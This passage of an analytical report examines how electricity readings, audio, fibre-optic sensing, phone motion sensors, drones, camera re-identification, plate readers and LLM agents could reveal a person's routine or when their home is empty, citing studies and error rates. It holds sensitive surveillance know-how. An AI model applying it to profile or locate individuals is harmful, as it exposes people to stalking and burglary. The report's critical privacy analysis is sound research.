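Utilities often hold much coarser data than researchers use. *Questionnaire-Guided Disaggregation of Energy Appliance Use for Domestic Smart Meter Data* (2026) notes that Irish smart meters record one reading every 30 minutes, whereas published models train on readings one to six seconds apart. In a half-hourly record, a kettle used briefly can look the same as a 300-watt appliance left running for the whole half-hour. Irish homes also lack the separate appliance measurements that most models need for training. High accuracy on second-by-second data is therefore poor evidence of what someone could learn from an ordinary Irish household's record.

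That paper proposes asking residents a few questions, such as what heats their water, whether they charge an electric car and how many fridges they have. The method was meant for energy companies, but a neighbour can see the car and a former partner could answer all of the questions. An attacker may not need much expertise either, since *DeviceScope* (2025) presents a tool that helps non-experts find appliance patterns in electricity data.

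Suppose Ruth's fridge, router and other background devices use 0.06 kilowatt-hours every half-hour. While she is swimming on a Tuesday, the three meter readings between half past six and eight o'clock are all 0.06. If she had stayed in to read under an 8-watt lamp, they would have been 0.064, so the house could have looked empty while she was home. A washing machine on a timer could make the house look occupied while she was out.

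Several weeks of half-hourly electricity data should be better at revealing a routine or a long absence than one evening's data is at showing whether Ruth is home right now. If she cooks and watches television on most evenings, but her electricity use is flat every Tuesday evening, she probably goes out on Tuesdays. A fortnight's holiday would stand out even more clearly.

### How the three compare

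| | Network traffic | Wi-Fi sensing | Electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the observer has to be | In Wi-Fi range, or at the internet provider | About 20 metres from the building or closer, in the *Lend Me Your Beam* test | Anywhere, with access to the meter's readings |
| Equipment | One ordinary computer, or several receivers to locate devices | A laptop with a suitable Wi-Fi card | None beyond a computer |
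| What it shows | Which devices are active, idle or gone | Whether a body is moving or breathing near a Wi-Fi device | When the home uses more than its minimum |
| Whether it identifies a person | Indirectly, through a phone or laptop | Only with labelled recordings from the same position | No, only the household |
| Common cause of error | A phone left at home or not in use | A person sitting still, far from a device | A quiet evening, or an appliance on a timer |

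The three sources fail in different situations. If Ruth goes swimming without her phone, both a location trace and network traffic could suggest that she is at home. Wi-Fi sensing would probably show that the house is empty, and the electricity readings would stay close to their minimum. An observer with two of these sources could catch errors that would result from relying on either alone, although no published test described here measured how much that helps.

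An ordinary burglar within 20 metres of a house can look for lights or a car, or ring the doorbell. The technical methods are more useful to a neighbour or stalker who wants to watch for weeks without being noticed, or who can't see the windows. Internet providers and electricity companies already hold records on many homes, so anyone who buys, steals or demands those records can study many households without going near them.

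## Reading presence and activity from sound

Sound can reveal a person's presence even when they aren't using a device. People make noise when they type, cook, cough or close a door, and software can recognise these noises without understanding speech. The main difficulty for an attacker is getting a microphone, or something that works like one, close enough.

### From a recording to a judgement

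Most systems take roughly the same steps:

1. Software cuts the recording into short segments, often one to ten seconds long.
2. It measures how much energy each segment has in different bands of pitch. A slammed door and a running tap produce very different patterns.
3. A neural network condenses each pattern into an embedding.
4. A classifier turns the embedding into probabilities for labels such as "keyboard", "cough" or "absence".
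5. Another model combines the results over minutes or hours, which is known as smoothing, and decides whether anyone is there.

Smoothing is necessary because people are quiet much of the time. Suppose Ruth, the dental hygienist, is reading at home and makes one audible sound every five minutes. A detector that judged each second separately would find nobody in 299 seconds out of 300. A simple fix is to assume she is still there for ten minutes after each sound, but this also extends the effect of each false detection. If the detector wrongly reports a human sound in one second out of every thousand, there is a 45% chance of at least one false report in any ten minutes when the house is empty, so the system would call the empty house occupied almost half the time.

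Nicolaou and Efstratiou (2026), in *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities*, tested smoothing on a week of recordings of one person living alone in a holiday home. Their classifier named the right activity in 70% of single ten-second segments. When it took a majority vote over a whole activity, such as cooking a meal, it was right 81% of the time. An attacker would do somewhat worse, because the researchers already knew when each activity began and ended.

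### Hearing a person and knowing that someone is home

A sleeping person may make no detectable sound, and a radio can play speech in an empty room. *From Sound to Occupancy* (Chae and Son, 2026) therefore treats detecting human sounds and detecting presence as separate tasks. Chae and Son want to control office lights and heating, because ordinary motion sensors can switch the lights off when people sit still. They knew of no public dataset that pairs office audio with occupancy records, so they tested the detection of human sounds on office audio and the detection of presence on data from homes.

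The office test used a network trained on artificial scenes that combined recordings of empty rooms with office noises and read speech. The main measure is the chance that a random second with a human sound scores higher than a random second without one, so guessing gets 0.5. The network scored 0.95 on artificial scenes from three rooms not used in training, and 0.87 on recordings from real offices. A simpler method, which used only the average and spread of each pitch band, scored 0.76 in the real offices. The real recordings total only 27 minutes, and the people in them were performing scripted sounds.

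The home data came from six homes in Colorado, where other researchers had placed sensors in shared rooms, but never in bedrooms, for four to eight weeks each. They published a coarse loudness curve instead of the audio. Phone location logs, sign-in sheets and camera images showed whether anyone was home. Chae and Son trained on five homes and tested on the sixth, which resembles the situation of an attacker who has no labelled data from the target's home.

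On the same scale, their model scored 0.75 on average and between 0.67 and 0.83 in individual homes. Simpler methods did about as well. For yes-or-no answers, the average of the model's accuracy on occupied and empty periods was 68%, compared with about 90% for LeakyBeam, the Wi-Fi system, in much shorter tests with no one asleep. The sound model also received the time of day, which may account for some of the 68%. The researchers didn't test how accurate predictions from the time of day alone would be.

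Loudness alone was worse than guessing in two of the six homes, probably because people are home but quiet at night. The homes were loudest in the ten minutes after somebody arrived and the ten minutes before somebody left, with long quiet stretches in between. A system therefore has to detect arrivals and departures and remember them. When Ruth's front door closes at half past six, she has probably gone out if two silent hours follow, or come in if the sounds of a kettle and a running tap follow. But if she came home and went straight to bed, the recording would sound much like a departure.

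Several weeks of arrival and departure times would make a timetable, but Chae and Son didn't try to build one.

### Removing the speech

People who object to a microphone at home usually worry about their conversations. Chae and Son tested how much speech an attacker could recover after obtaining the data their sensor sends to a server, for example by breaking into the server. The attacker tried to transcribe the words and to identify the speaker from 40 candidates. Random guessing would identify the speaker 2.5% of the time.

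| What the device sends | Words recovered | Speaker identified | Score for detecting human sounds in real offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch-band measurements, 100 times a second | 94% | 98% | Not reported |
| Average and spread of each band, once a second | 1% | 94% | 0.76 |
| An embedding of 32 numbers, once a second | 0.7% | 69% | 0.87 |
| The same, trained to hide the speaker | 0.5% | 55% | 0.87 |
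| Probabilities for 16 kinds of sound, trained to hide the speaker | 0.1% | 38% | 0.87 |

A single summary per second removes the words, because speech sounds change many times a second, but it keeps a voice's pitch range and tone, which change much less. The test conditions favoured the attacker, who had clean, close-up recordings and labelled samples of all 40 voices. But a better attack might recover more than the ones the researchers built.

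These measures don't hide whether anyone is home. The server determines whether a room is occupied, so anyone who breaks into the server can get that result directly. The speaker's identity matters mostly in shared homes, where it could show which resident is in.

The problem Nicolaou and Efstratiou address arose in elderly care. An earlier project had put microphones in three care homes for a year to assess the fall risk of residents with dementia, and residents and carers were reluctant to consent because the microphones could pick up conversations. The project therefore stopped recording whenever its system detected speech, but a radio in the background could make the system miss much of a resident's day. The researchers' new filter instead turns down the speech within each moment and pitch band and leaves the other sounds.

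They tested the filter by adding speech 5 decibels louder than the background to the holiday-home recordings. Speech-recognition software recovered 89% of the words before filtering and 7% afterwards, compared with about 3% expected to match by chance. The classifier's combined score for precision and recall, averaged across nine activities, was 0.80 without the added speech, 0.18 with it and 0.66 after filtering. Vacuum cleaning and watching television remained easy to recognise, while recognition of dishwashing and eating worsened most.

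One of the nine labels was "absence". Without added speech, the classifier's precision for absence was 65% and its recall was 80%. After the researchers added speech and filtered it out, precision was 67% and recall was 57%. Precision was low partly because only 300 of the 2,643 test clips were of absence. The results without added speech imply that the classifier wrongly labelled about 130 (between 5% and 6%) of the other 2,343 clips as absence. With the same error rate and recall, precision would be about 94% in a home that was empty half the time.

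That is still a favourable estimate, because the classifier had learned from other recordings of the same home, and none of the nine labels was sleep. The recordings covered only the living room and kitchen, so "absence" doesn't necessarily mean the person had left the house. Nicolaou and Efstratiou acknowledge that the filter doesn't protect routines, since the system's purpose is to recognise activities.

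### Other homes and other microphones

As with Wi-Fi sensing, a model trained on sound from one home may fail in another. Each room adds echoes that depend on its size, walls and furniture. Microphones differ in sensitivity and in the pitches they pick up, and moving one across the room changes how loud the fridge is relative to footsteps. People also own different kettles and close doors differently.

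Nicolaou and Efstratiou collected phone recordings from nine people at home. A classifier trained only on the other participants identified a new person's activity 23% of the time, no better than random guessing among the four possible activities. A version trained on all nine and tested on a second group, mostly recorded with a different app, was right 51% of the time. Always answering "washing dishes" would have done as well, because 51% of the second group's clips were of that activity.

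Subtracting each room's background noise raised the detection score from 0.83 to 0.87 in Chae and Son's tests in real offices. But the software still needs a cut-off score above which it reports a human sound, and the best cut-off differs from room to room. The owner of a sensor can set it using periods when the building is known to be empty, but an attacker may not know of any such periods.

### Fibre-optic cables

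A fibre-optic internet cable can act as a long row of vibration sensors. In distributed acoustic sensing, an instrument at one end sends laser pulses down the fibre, and tiny imperfections in the glass scatter some of the light back. Vibrations stretch or squeeze the fibre slightly, which shifts the phase of the returning light (the position of the wave in its cycle). Even a pedestrian's step on the ground above can cause a shift, as *Intelligent Travel Activity Monitoring* (2025) describes.

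*Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (Dalgleish, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) describes the technology as far from widespread use, although engineers have already used it to find more than 100 water leaks in England. The study brought together 48 people who live near a research cable between Southampton and London. Their worries included hacking, loss of privacy and misuse by the state.

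Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding an Ear in Plain Sight*, tested what ordinary telecom fibre could pick up indoors. They taped four metres of it along a skirting board and played sound at the volume of loud speech from a metre away, but recovered nothing. When they struck the floor beside the fibre with a leather shoe, they detected every step, because the vibration travelled through the floor instead of the air.

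To pick up speech, Zhang and colleagues wound the fibre around a hollow cylinder. Sound makes the cylinder swell and shrink slightly, and the effect adds up because every turn of fibre stretches with it. With this device in the room, they recovered over 80% of the information in speech within two metres. They also distinguished 14 kinds of household sound better than chance, and used three cylinders to locate sounds in a 27-square-metre room to within about 77 centimetres on average.

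The attack requires access to both the home and the point where the provider splits the cable between customers. The researchers concede that someone with that access has other ways to spy. Unlike a hidden microphone, the fibre needs no electricity and gives off no radio signal, but this advantage matters more in an embassy than in Ruth's terraced house.

An attacker might not always have to install a cylinder. In *Privacy Concerns of DAS*, Smith, Lythgoe and colleagues (2026) recovered and automatically transcribed speech from fibres already in use for a geophysical survey. They found coiled fibre more sensitive than straight fibre, and internet installers often leave spare cable in coils. But they give no accuracy figures in the conference abstract, and they say that recovery depends on the recording conditions. It's also an open question whether an eavesdropper could use only the light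 that carries the internet traffic, without sending laser pulses. A project at Chalmers, *Fiber Networks as Unintended Microphone Arrays*, is investigating this until 2030.

These experiments recovered words, footsteps and household sounds, but none monitored a resident for weeks or tested whether the fibre could show when a home was empty.

### Phone motion sensors

Apps can usually read a phone's motion sensors, which detect tilting and shaking, without asking the user. When the phone plays speech through its loudspeaker, the vibration reaches these sensors through its body. A malicious app could use them to recover the other side of a speakerphone call or a voice assistant's answers. The sensors are of little use for overhearing people in the room, since speech travelling through the air barely affects them.

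Ji, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *From Profiling to Parameterization*, trained a model entirely on simulated vibrations and tested it on six types of phone that were not in its training data. With the phone on a desk at full volume, the model recovered 46% of the words on average, ranging from 24% on a Pixel 9 to 68% on a Mi 11 Youth. At half volume, the average fell to 11%. Headphones would probably defeat the attack.

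*StealthyIMU*, a 2023 paper by Sun, Xia and colleagues, is the closest this research has come to recovering a routine. They used the predictable phrasing of voice assistants and navigation apps to extract calendar entries, contacts and places. After ten trips with spoken directions home, they could locate a user's home with an average error of 11 metres. From the directions on a single journey, they could usually reconstruct the route to within 30 metres. If Ruth's phone read out a reminder to go swimming at half past six, an app using this method could learn of the appointment without inferring it from her movements.

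Since 2021, Android has required apps to declare a special permission before reading the sensors more than 200 times a second. Najeeb, Rafay and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch in Time*, report that *StealthyIMU* got 86% of sentences fully right with that permission but only 37% without it. Their own method got 58% without it. They describe how an attacker could assemble a daily routine from such sentences, but they didn't test this. The approach depends on what the phone says aloud, so it would reveal nothing about someone whose phone doesn't read out calendar entries or directions.

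### Who could use sound

All of these attacks require control of a sensor in or very near the home, or of the server that receives its data. A stranger would have to break into one of them. A care provider or device maker may already have lawful access, and a former partner may have set up the smart speaker. Someone who can plant a microphone can also listen to it themselves, so machine learning mainly saves them time. Three weeks of continuous audio is 504 hours.

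Microphones outside the home can also be networked. Flock Safety, an American surveillance company, had planned to use its gunshot-detecting street microphones to listen for human distress, but ended the pilot in July 2026, according to Techdirt's *microphones* page. The feature was for detecting emergencies, not learning anyone's schedule.

Evidence from real cases is scarce. A news search for people using sound to learn when someone was home found reports of ordinary bugging that did not mention machine learning or an inferred schedule. RIA Novosti's *Жителя Подмосковья оштрафовали за слежку за сожительницей через диктофон* (2026) reports that a court fined a man near Moscow 100,000 roubles for spying on his partner with a recorder hidden in her house. Lenta.ru's *Россиянин записывал разговоры бывшей и прятался на чердаке* (2026), which appears to cover the same case, reports that he also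 hid in her attic.

Prosecutors in St Petersburg accuse a woman of fitting her former husband's car with a tracker that transmitted the car's location and the conversations inside it. *В Петербурге сталкерша поставила "жучок" в машину бывшего мужа* (Кара-Сал, 2026) reports that she allegedly posted information from those conversations on social media. The GPS signal already showed his movements, so she did not need to infer them from sound.

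One news search can't show that nobody has done this. A victim may never find the sensor, and a court report may mention a hidden recorder without explaining how the offender analysed the recordings. But the known cases suggest that people with access to a target's home or car have simpler methods, and the published accuracy in unfamiliar homes gives a stranger little reason to use sound.

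## Following people with drones and camera networks

Cameras can show where someone goes after leaving home, which a microphone or Wi-Fi receiver near the home reveals little about. A fixed camera records whoever passes, a drone can fly to wherever a person is, and software can combine the footage from both into a record of the person's movements.

### From footage to a movement record

The software works in four steps:

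1. It finds each person or vehicle in a frame and draws a box around it.
2. It links the boxes from one frame to the next into a track, mainly by assuming that things move only a little between frames.
3. It turns each track into an embedding and compares it with embeddings from other cameras. If two are close enough, it treats them as the same person or vehicle. This is cross-camera matching.
4. It stores each track as an event with a time, a place and a description, so that a user can search the events without watching the video.

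Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) describes a search tool from the American company Flock Safety that takes a request in plain language and finds a few dozen relevant images in seconds.

Mistakes in the early steps carry through to the later ones. If two people cross paths and the tracker swaps them, all later observations go on the wrong person's record. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called FarSight that stores patches of each person's appearance to correct such swaps. It also uses a second detector, because the first sometimes mistook traffic cones for people. FarSight then compares face, gait and body shape, and relies less on the face when the picture of it is poor.

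Liu and colleagues tested the FarSight software on 424 people filmed from up to a kilometre away or from a raised position, including from drones. When the person was certain to be on the software's list, the right name was among its top 20 candidates 96% of the time if the face was visible and 91% if it wasn't. In a harder test, the software also had to reject strangers. When it was set to falsely match 1% of people who weren't on the list, it missed 45% of the listed people whose faces were visible and 69% of those whose faces weren't. At that setting, if 1,000 strangers and one target passed a camera, the software would raise about ten false alarms and have a 55% chance of flagging the target, even with the target's face visible.

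Other systems do worse. In an evaluation by the US standards agency NIST, which gave each system one frontal photograph per person, FarSight missed 32% of listed people at the same false-match rate, and two commercial systems missed 53% and 66%.

Searching a crowd for one face is still unreliable at long range. Following someone between neighbouring cameras is easier, because only a few people could have walked from one to the other in the time available. A camera outside the surgery where Ruth, the hypothetical dental hygienist, works would need to tell her apart from perhaps ten colleagues.

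### How height, angle, clothing and darkness affect matching

Researchers usually test aerial matching by giving software a drone picture of a person and having it rank pictures from ground cameras. The right person is always among them. *ProAlign* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used still pictures taken in daylight. *VReID-XFD* (Hambarde, Proença and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest using video taken from up to 120 metres high, with volunteers who changed clothes between sessions. *AG-VPReID.VIR* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) matched infrared video to ordinary video.

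| Test | Drone footage | Ground footage | First guess right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProAlign* | Daylight, 15 to 45 metres up | Daylight | 92% |
| *VReID-XFD* | Daylight, 6 to 120 metres up | Daylight | 38% |
| *AG-VPReID.VIR* | Daylight, 15 to 45 metres up | Infrared | 47% |
| *AG-VPReID.VIR* | Infrared, 15 to 45 metres up | Daylight | 20% |

Height lowered scores the most in Hambarde and colleagues' contest, which scored each method out of 100 by how high it ranked all the clips of the right person. The average score fell from 33 at low altitude to 18 at very high altitude, where a person is only a few pixels tall and the software can use little except rough shape and colour. Filming from straight overhead instead of at a shallow angle lowered the score by only about three points. Rajbhandari and Chakravarthi (2026), in *Scale-Aware Vision-Language Adaptation for Extreme Far-Distance Video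 Person Re-identification*, later used a larger vision model on the same benchmark and raised the best overall score only slightly, from 32.9 to 35.7.

A few metres of height can matter even when a drone flies low. In *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* (2026), first-guess accuracy fell from 36% to 16% when the drone rose from 10 metres to 15. But Li and colleagues' method did far better from 15 metres and above, so height can't be the only thing that affects accuracy. The tests used different cameras, training footage and lists of candidates, so comparisons within one test are much more trustworthy than comparisons between them.

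A change of clothes removes one of the best clues for recognising someone. *SAS-VPReID* (2026), which describes the contest's winning method, explains that software can use body shape instead, but that this usually takes a sharper picture than a distant drone provides. Hambarde and colleagues didn't measure the effect of clothing separately. That effect matters a great deal for inferring a routine, which requires recognising the same person on different days. High accuracy on footage from a single afternoon is weak evidence that a drone could recognise Ruth on another day.

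Infrared cameras work in the dark but lose colour and most detail. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gap between their two results, 47% and 20%, to this loss. However, they added 1,184 people to the list of candidates only when the search started from an infrared picture, which could explain much of the gap. A fairer comparison is between two searches that both started from infrared pictures and included the added people. Software was right 36% of the time when both cameras were on the ground and 20% when the infrared camera was on a drone.

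### What a drone adds and what limits it

*Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance*, a 2025 survey by Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, lists the advantages of watching from the air: a wide view with fewer obstructions, quick movement, launch from a distance, and the ability to stay out of sight. One flight might show that a car is missing from a drive, and repeated flights at the same hour over several weeks might show that it is missing every Tuesday. Somebody could learn this about a house on an open street by walking past, so a drone helps most when a wall, gate or long drive hides the house.

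Small drones can't stay in the air for long. Flights in the infrared study lasted 15 minutes, and an ordinary consumer drone flies for roughly half an hour on a battery. Larger aircraft can fly for much longer, and the survey describes a petrol-powered one that can stay up for eight hours at 400 metres and photograph a square kilometre at a time.

People on the ground can often hear and see a small drone at the heights where matching works well. If the pilot flies higher to avoid notice, people shrink to a few pixels in the image. A zoom lens helps but narrows the view. Many countries also cap ordinary drone flights at about 120 metres and require the pilot to keep the aircraft in sight. A criminal may ignore these rules, but a hovering drone can still draw attention.

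### Watching a whole city

Wide-area surveillance records everybody, so its operators don't have to choose whom to follow. The best-known military system, Gorgon Stare, combined up to 368 cameras on a large drone and produced images of 1.8 billion pixels. According to the survey, it could watch an area 10 kilometres by 10 from an altitude of 7 kilometres and pick out objects 15 centimetres wide. But 1.8 billion pixels spread evenly over 100 square kilometres would each cover a square about 24 centimetres wide, so the finer resolution must apply to a smaller area. At either resolution, a person seen from above would be only a few pixels across.

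Baltimore's police tried a civilian version in 2020, when a contractor, Persistent Surveillance Systems, flew small planes with cameras over the city. According to the federal appeals court that ruled on the programme in 2021, the planes flew at least 40 hours a week and covered about 90% of the city for an estimated 12 hours a day, weather permitting. They took one image per second, each covering about 32 square miles (83 square kilometres). The contract limited flights to daylight and resolution to one pixel per person or vehicle, although the technology could have done more.

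An analyst can follow a person who appears as a single pixel, even though the face is unrecognisable. The contractor's staff started at a crime scene and traced the dots backwards and forwards through the images to see where people and vehicles had come from and gone. They could then check street cameras and number-plate readers along the route for a closer view. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 14 metres between images, so two similar dots in heavy traffic could be hard to tell apart, and any tunnel or multi-storey car park would interrupt the track.

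Darkness also broke the tracks every evening, so an analyst couldn't follow a dot from one day to the next. But most people end the day at home, and as with phone data, an analyst can use the address to identify the person. Ruth lives alone, so a dot that leaves her house on a summer evening and stops at the swimming pool is probably her.

### Locating devices inside a building

Drones can also locate Wi-Fi devices through walls. Abedi and Vasisht (2022), in *Non-cooperative wi-fi localization and its privacy implications*, built a device called Wi-Peep, which weighs less than 10 grams and costs $20. It exploits a weakness in the Wi-Fi standard to make devices respond even though it isn't part of their network. It then measures how long each response takes to arrive:

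distance = c × (t − d) / 2

Here c is the speed of light, t is the time between sending a message and receiving the response, and d is the device's own delay before responding. Dividing by two accounts for the round trip. Radio waves travel 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a timing error of ten nanoseconds shifts the estimate by 1.5 metres. One distance places the device somewhere on a sphere around the drone, and measurements from many points along the flight narrow this to one position.

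Abedi and Vasisht flew Wi-Peep over a house and located devices on several floors to within about a metre. *Beware of Flying Dones* (2022), an account of the results, reports errors of under half a metre for a device on an upstairs table and up to 2 metres on the main floor. Errors in the basement were generally lower than on the main floor.

An error of two metres is enough to put a phone in the wrong room, but the result would still usually show which part of the house it was in. A single flight shows where the phone is at just one moment, and someone who only wants to know whether it is home can detect its signal from the street. The security company Kaspersky considers the immediate risk low because the attack takes a lot of work and the attacker has to get near the target.

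In *Take Me Home, Wi-Fi Drone*, Hou, Yu and Wu (2026) designed a drone that imitates a missing hiker's home Wi-Fi network, so that the hiker's phone tries to reconnect and reveals its direction. In a forest test covering 40,000 square metres, the drone detected the phone within four minutes and located it with an error of 5 metres. The main design needs the network's name and password, which the hiker's family can give to rescuers. This requirement would stop most strangers from misusing the drone, but not someone who used to live with the target.

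### Police drones sent to emergency calls

Some police forces keep drones in charging docks and send one when an emergency call comes in. The drone can arrive before a patrol car and show officers whether there is a fire, a weapon or nothing at all. Flock Safety sells such a system, listed as "Drone as First Responder" in the product menu of its *What Is Traffic Analytics?*. Its chief executive calls drones the company's fastest-growing business, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*.

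A recording from one of these flights can show who was outside an address, what they were wearing and which vehicles were there. If the camera runs during the journey, it also records gardens and streets unrelated to the call. Emergencies rarely happen near one household often enough for these flights to reveal its routine. The recordings become more useful when software can search them together with other records. *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* (Hively, 2026) reports that Flock feeds drone footage into searchable databases along with records of vehicles and pedestrians.

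### How plate readers turn sightings into patterns

Tracking vehicles by number plate avoids most of the difficulties of recognising people. A plate is designed to be readable and doesn't change from day to day, and a government register links it to an owner. An automated reader photographs each passing vehicle, converts the plate to text, and stores it with the time, the place and details such as the vehicle's colour and make. Sorting the records by plate shows where and when each vehicle was photographed.

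Suppose one license plate reader stands between Ruth's house and the pool. It records her car going out at 18:35 on Tuesday and coming back at 20:10. After three such Tuesdays, simple counting would suggest a weekly habit and the hours when her house is empty. The record would be wrong about her if she lent someone the car, and it would miss her if she took the bus.

Software can list vehicles that travel together by counting how often each pair of license plates passes the same readers close together in time. A single joint sighting is almost no evidence that two drivers know each other. If a reader records 6,000 vehicles a day, for example, a car passes it within a minute of about eight others on average, and more in rush hour. Repeated sightings can also mislead, because two strangers who start work at the same time might pass one reader together every weekday. Joint sightings at several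 unrelated places and at odd hours are much stronger evidence.

Flock has built these methods into products. *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* (Greenwood, 2026) describes one product that alerts police when a suspect vehicle appears in several states, and others that find vehicles repeatedly seen together or at multiple locations. In *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (2026), Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues that such tools change what plate data are used for, distinguishing between investigating a vehicle that police already suspect and generating suspicion where there was none.

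A newer Flock tool, OS Investigate, can find vehicles by their pattern of movement alone. The Next Web reports that WIRED reconstructed the tool from files exposed through Flock's login pages. Of the ready-made searches WIRED examined, 19 looked for patterns, and 14 needed no plate, name or physical description. One finds the vehicles seen most often in a neighbourhood over the previous 14 days, to identify likely witnesses. Another flags vehicles that visited at least three shops in three days. The tool can then add names, addresses, relatives and phone numbers from other databases. Flock didn't dispute these features, but said the tool was still in development with a small group of police partners and might change.

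How long police keep the data limits what such searches can find. In August 2026, Flock cut its default retention period to seven days. A week of records contains only one Tuesday, which isn't enough to show that Ruth swims every week. The 14-day search would also need a longer retention period.

*Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) reports on 1,200 log entries in which police used loitering labels to retrieve footage of people on foot as well as in cars.

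### The police case and the error rates

Police can use plate readers to find stolen cars, missing people and suspects without posting an officer at every junction. Greenwood cites Flock's statement that its technology supported more than a million criminal investigations and incidents in 2025. Over 40% of the customers Flock surveyed said the technology had helped recover at least half of the stolen vehicles found in their area.

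Plate readers plausibly help police, especially with stolen cars, where police are looking for a specific plate. But Flock's figures don't show how much they help. "Supported" could mean anything from solving a case to providing one unhelpful photograph, and the figures aren't compared with what police would have achieved without the readers. The ACLU's main figure, that under 1% of scanned vehicles have any link to wrongdoing, doesn't settle the question either, because a reader has to photograph every car to find the stolen one. That figure is a stronger argument against keeping the other 99% of the records than against reading the plates.

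There seems to be no public controlled test of how often Flock's cameras misread plates. The Institute for Justice, an American law firm that campaigns against plate-reader surveillance, lists a July 2026 news report whose headline says Flock cameras got the plate wrong 71% of the time in one California city. That figure more likely refers to alerts than to all readings, because cameras that misread 71% of plates would be nearly useless.

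A large share of alerts can be wrong even when the software reads most plates correctly. Suppose plate readers scan a million plates a day, of which 100 belong to vehicles on a police list. If the software misreads 1% of plates, and one misreading in fifty matches a listed plate, police would receive about 100 correct alerts and 200 false ones. An officer who checks the photograph before acting would catch many of the false ones. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists more than 100 incidents, including wrongful stops, but it covers only known cases, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

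Errors in pattern analysis are even harder to measure than misread plates, because a plate can be checked against the photograph but a judgment that a journey was "suspicious" can't. Officers can also mistake missing data for evidence. One driver told Stanley that the officer who stopped her doubted she had been in New Orleans because his system showed no sightings of her car there, and that she convinced him with a pamphlet from a whiskey museum.

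## How far machine learning lowers the cost

Anyone who wants to exploit a stranger's routine has to get data, clean and interpret them, identify the person, check the answer and act on it. Machine learning has made it much easier to identify the person, and to interpret the data when they are text or sound. It has reduced the work of getting data much less, and has barely changed the work of physically going to someone's home.

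### Getting the data

The largest measured fall in the cost of following someone came from GPS and mobile phones, not machine learning. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated what American federal agents would spend to track a suspect around the clock. They put an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour and assumed following a car secretly takes five agents in five cars.

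| Method | Cost of 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $184,800 | $275 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $70,760 | $105 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone company's location records | $30 to $2,800 | $0.04 to $4.17 |

GPS tracking is about 770 times cheaper than pursuit because agents don't have to follow the target by car. Of the $240, $200 pays for the four hours agents spend fitting and removing the device, and the rest is a monthly service fee. The cost of phone records is a range because companies charged the police different amounts in 2009.

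These estimates leave out the price of equipment and, more importantly here, the cost of reviewing or using the location data, so they cover only the first stage. They are also old and describe a police force with legal powers. A private attacker can't order a phone company to hand over records, but data brokers have given away large samples.

Machine learning makes some data easier to get by extracting a location from material that would otherwise be useless, such as a holiday photograph without a place tag. Similarly, Wi-Fi sensing can detect whether someone is home. But somebody still has to obtain the photograph or leave a laptop near the house to pick up the signals.

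### Cleaning and interpreting

Interpreting ordinary location points was already cheap, because it takes little more than counting. An analyst with a map could probably interpret the 250 points from Ruth, the hypothetical dental hygienist, in an hour, which would cost $50 at Bankston and Soltani's rate.

Machine learning saves far more when a person would need a long time to review the material. Listening to three weeks of continuous audio would take a person 504 hours and cost $25,200 at $50 an hour. Software that could do this work is still unreliable in unfamiliar homes.

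*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with people at inferring personal attributes from written posts. Two of the researchers spent a total of 112 hours inferring the age, job, location and other attributes of 520 Reddit users from their comments, which would cost about $2,240 at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. GPT-4 did the same job in 27.5 minutes for about $20, and its first guess agreed with theirs about 85% of the time. The widely quoted ratios of 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster come from this comparison.

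The speed ratio overstates GPT-4's advantage because it compares one person with eight copies of GPT-4 working at once. A single copy would have been about 30 times faster than a person. The researchers also had to rate how hard and how certain each answer was, which slowed them down. Because GPT-4 was marked against their answers, the experiment can't show which side was more accurate. The cost ratio is more reliable, but it applies only to guessing attributes, not to finding names.

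### Putting a name to the data

In the Swiss study by Thees and colleagues, agents tried to name 43 volunteers from simulated location traces. On average, each run took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 in model charges. All 43 runs cost about $96 and produced 18 correct names, or about $5.35 per correct name. That figure excludes the time the researchers spent building and adjusting the software, and the price of the traces, which they assumed the attacker already had.

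Lermen and colleagues spent between $1 and $4 on each online profile they gave to a web-searching agent. The agent correctly named 226 of their 338 Hacker News users, which works out to between $1.50 and $6 per correct name.

Neither team timed a human doing the same work, but Thees and colleagues think a person would probably take longer, and Lermen and colleagues write that it could take hours. Two other studies measured the cost of profiling people whose names the software already had. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, gave agents and human experts the names and affiliations of 30 computer scientists and asked for everything they could find. Casoria and Romano (2026), in *Social-HUMINT*, built profiles of 14 cybersecurity professionals from Facebook and LinkedIn.

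| Study | Task | Model cost and time | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | Guess attributes from posts | About 4 cents per person; 27.5 minutes for all 520 | Measured: 112 hours for all 520 |
| Thees and colleagues | Name the person behind a trace | $2.24; 17 minutes | None |
| Lermen and colleagues | Name the person behind posts | $1 to $4; minutes | Estimated: "hours" |
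| Chen and colleagues | Profile a named person | Under $3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro; 2 to 21 minutes, depending on the model | Measured: 18 minutes |
| Casoria and Romano | Profile a named person | $0.14 to $0.18; 8.5 minutes | None, only older software |

Chen and colleagues' human baseline suggests a much smaller saving than Staab's. Eighteen minutes of an expert's time costs $15 at $50 an hour, about five times the agent's $3. The $3 is a ceiling, though, because it is roughly what the agent would have cost on Gemini 2.5 Pro if Google had charged for all text at the higher rate it applies to the model's output.

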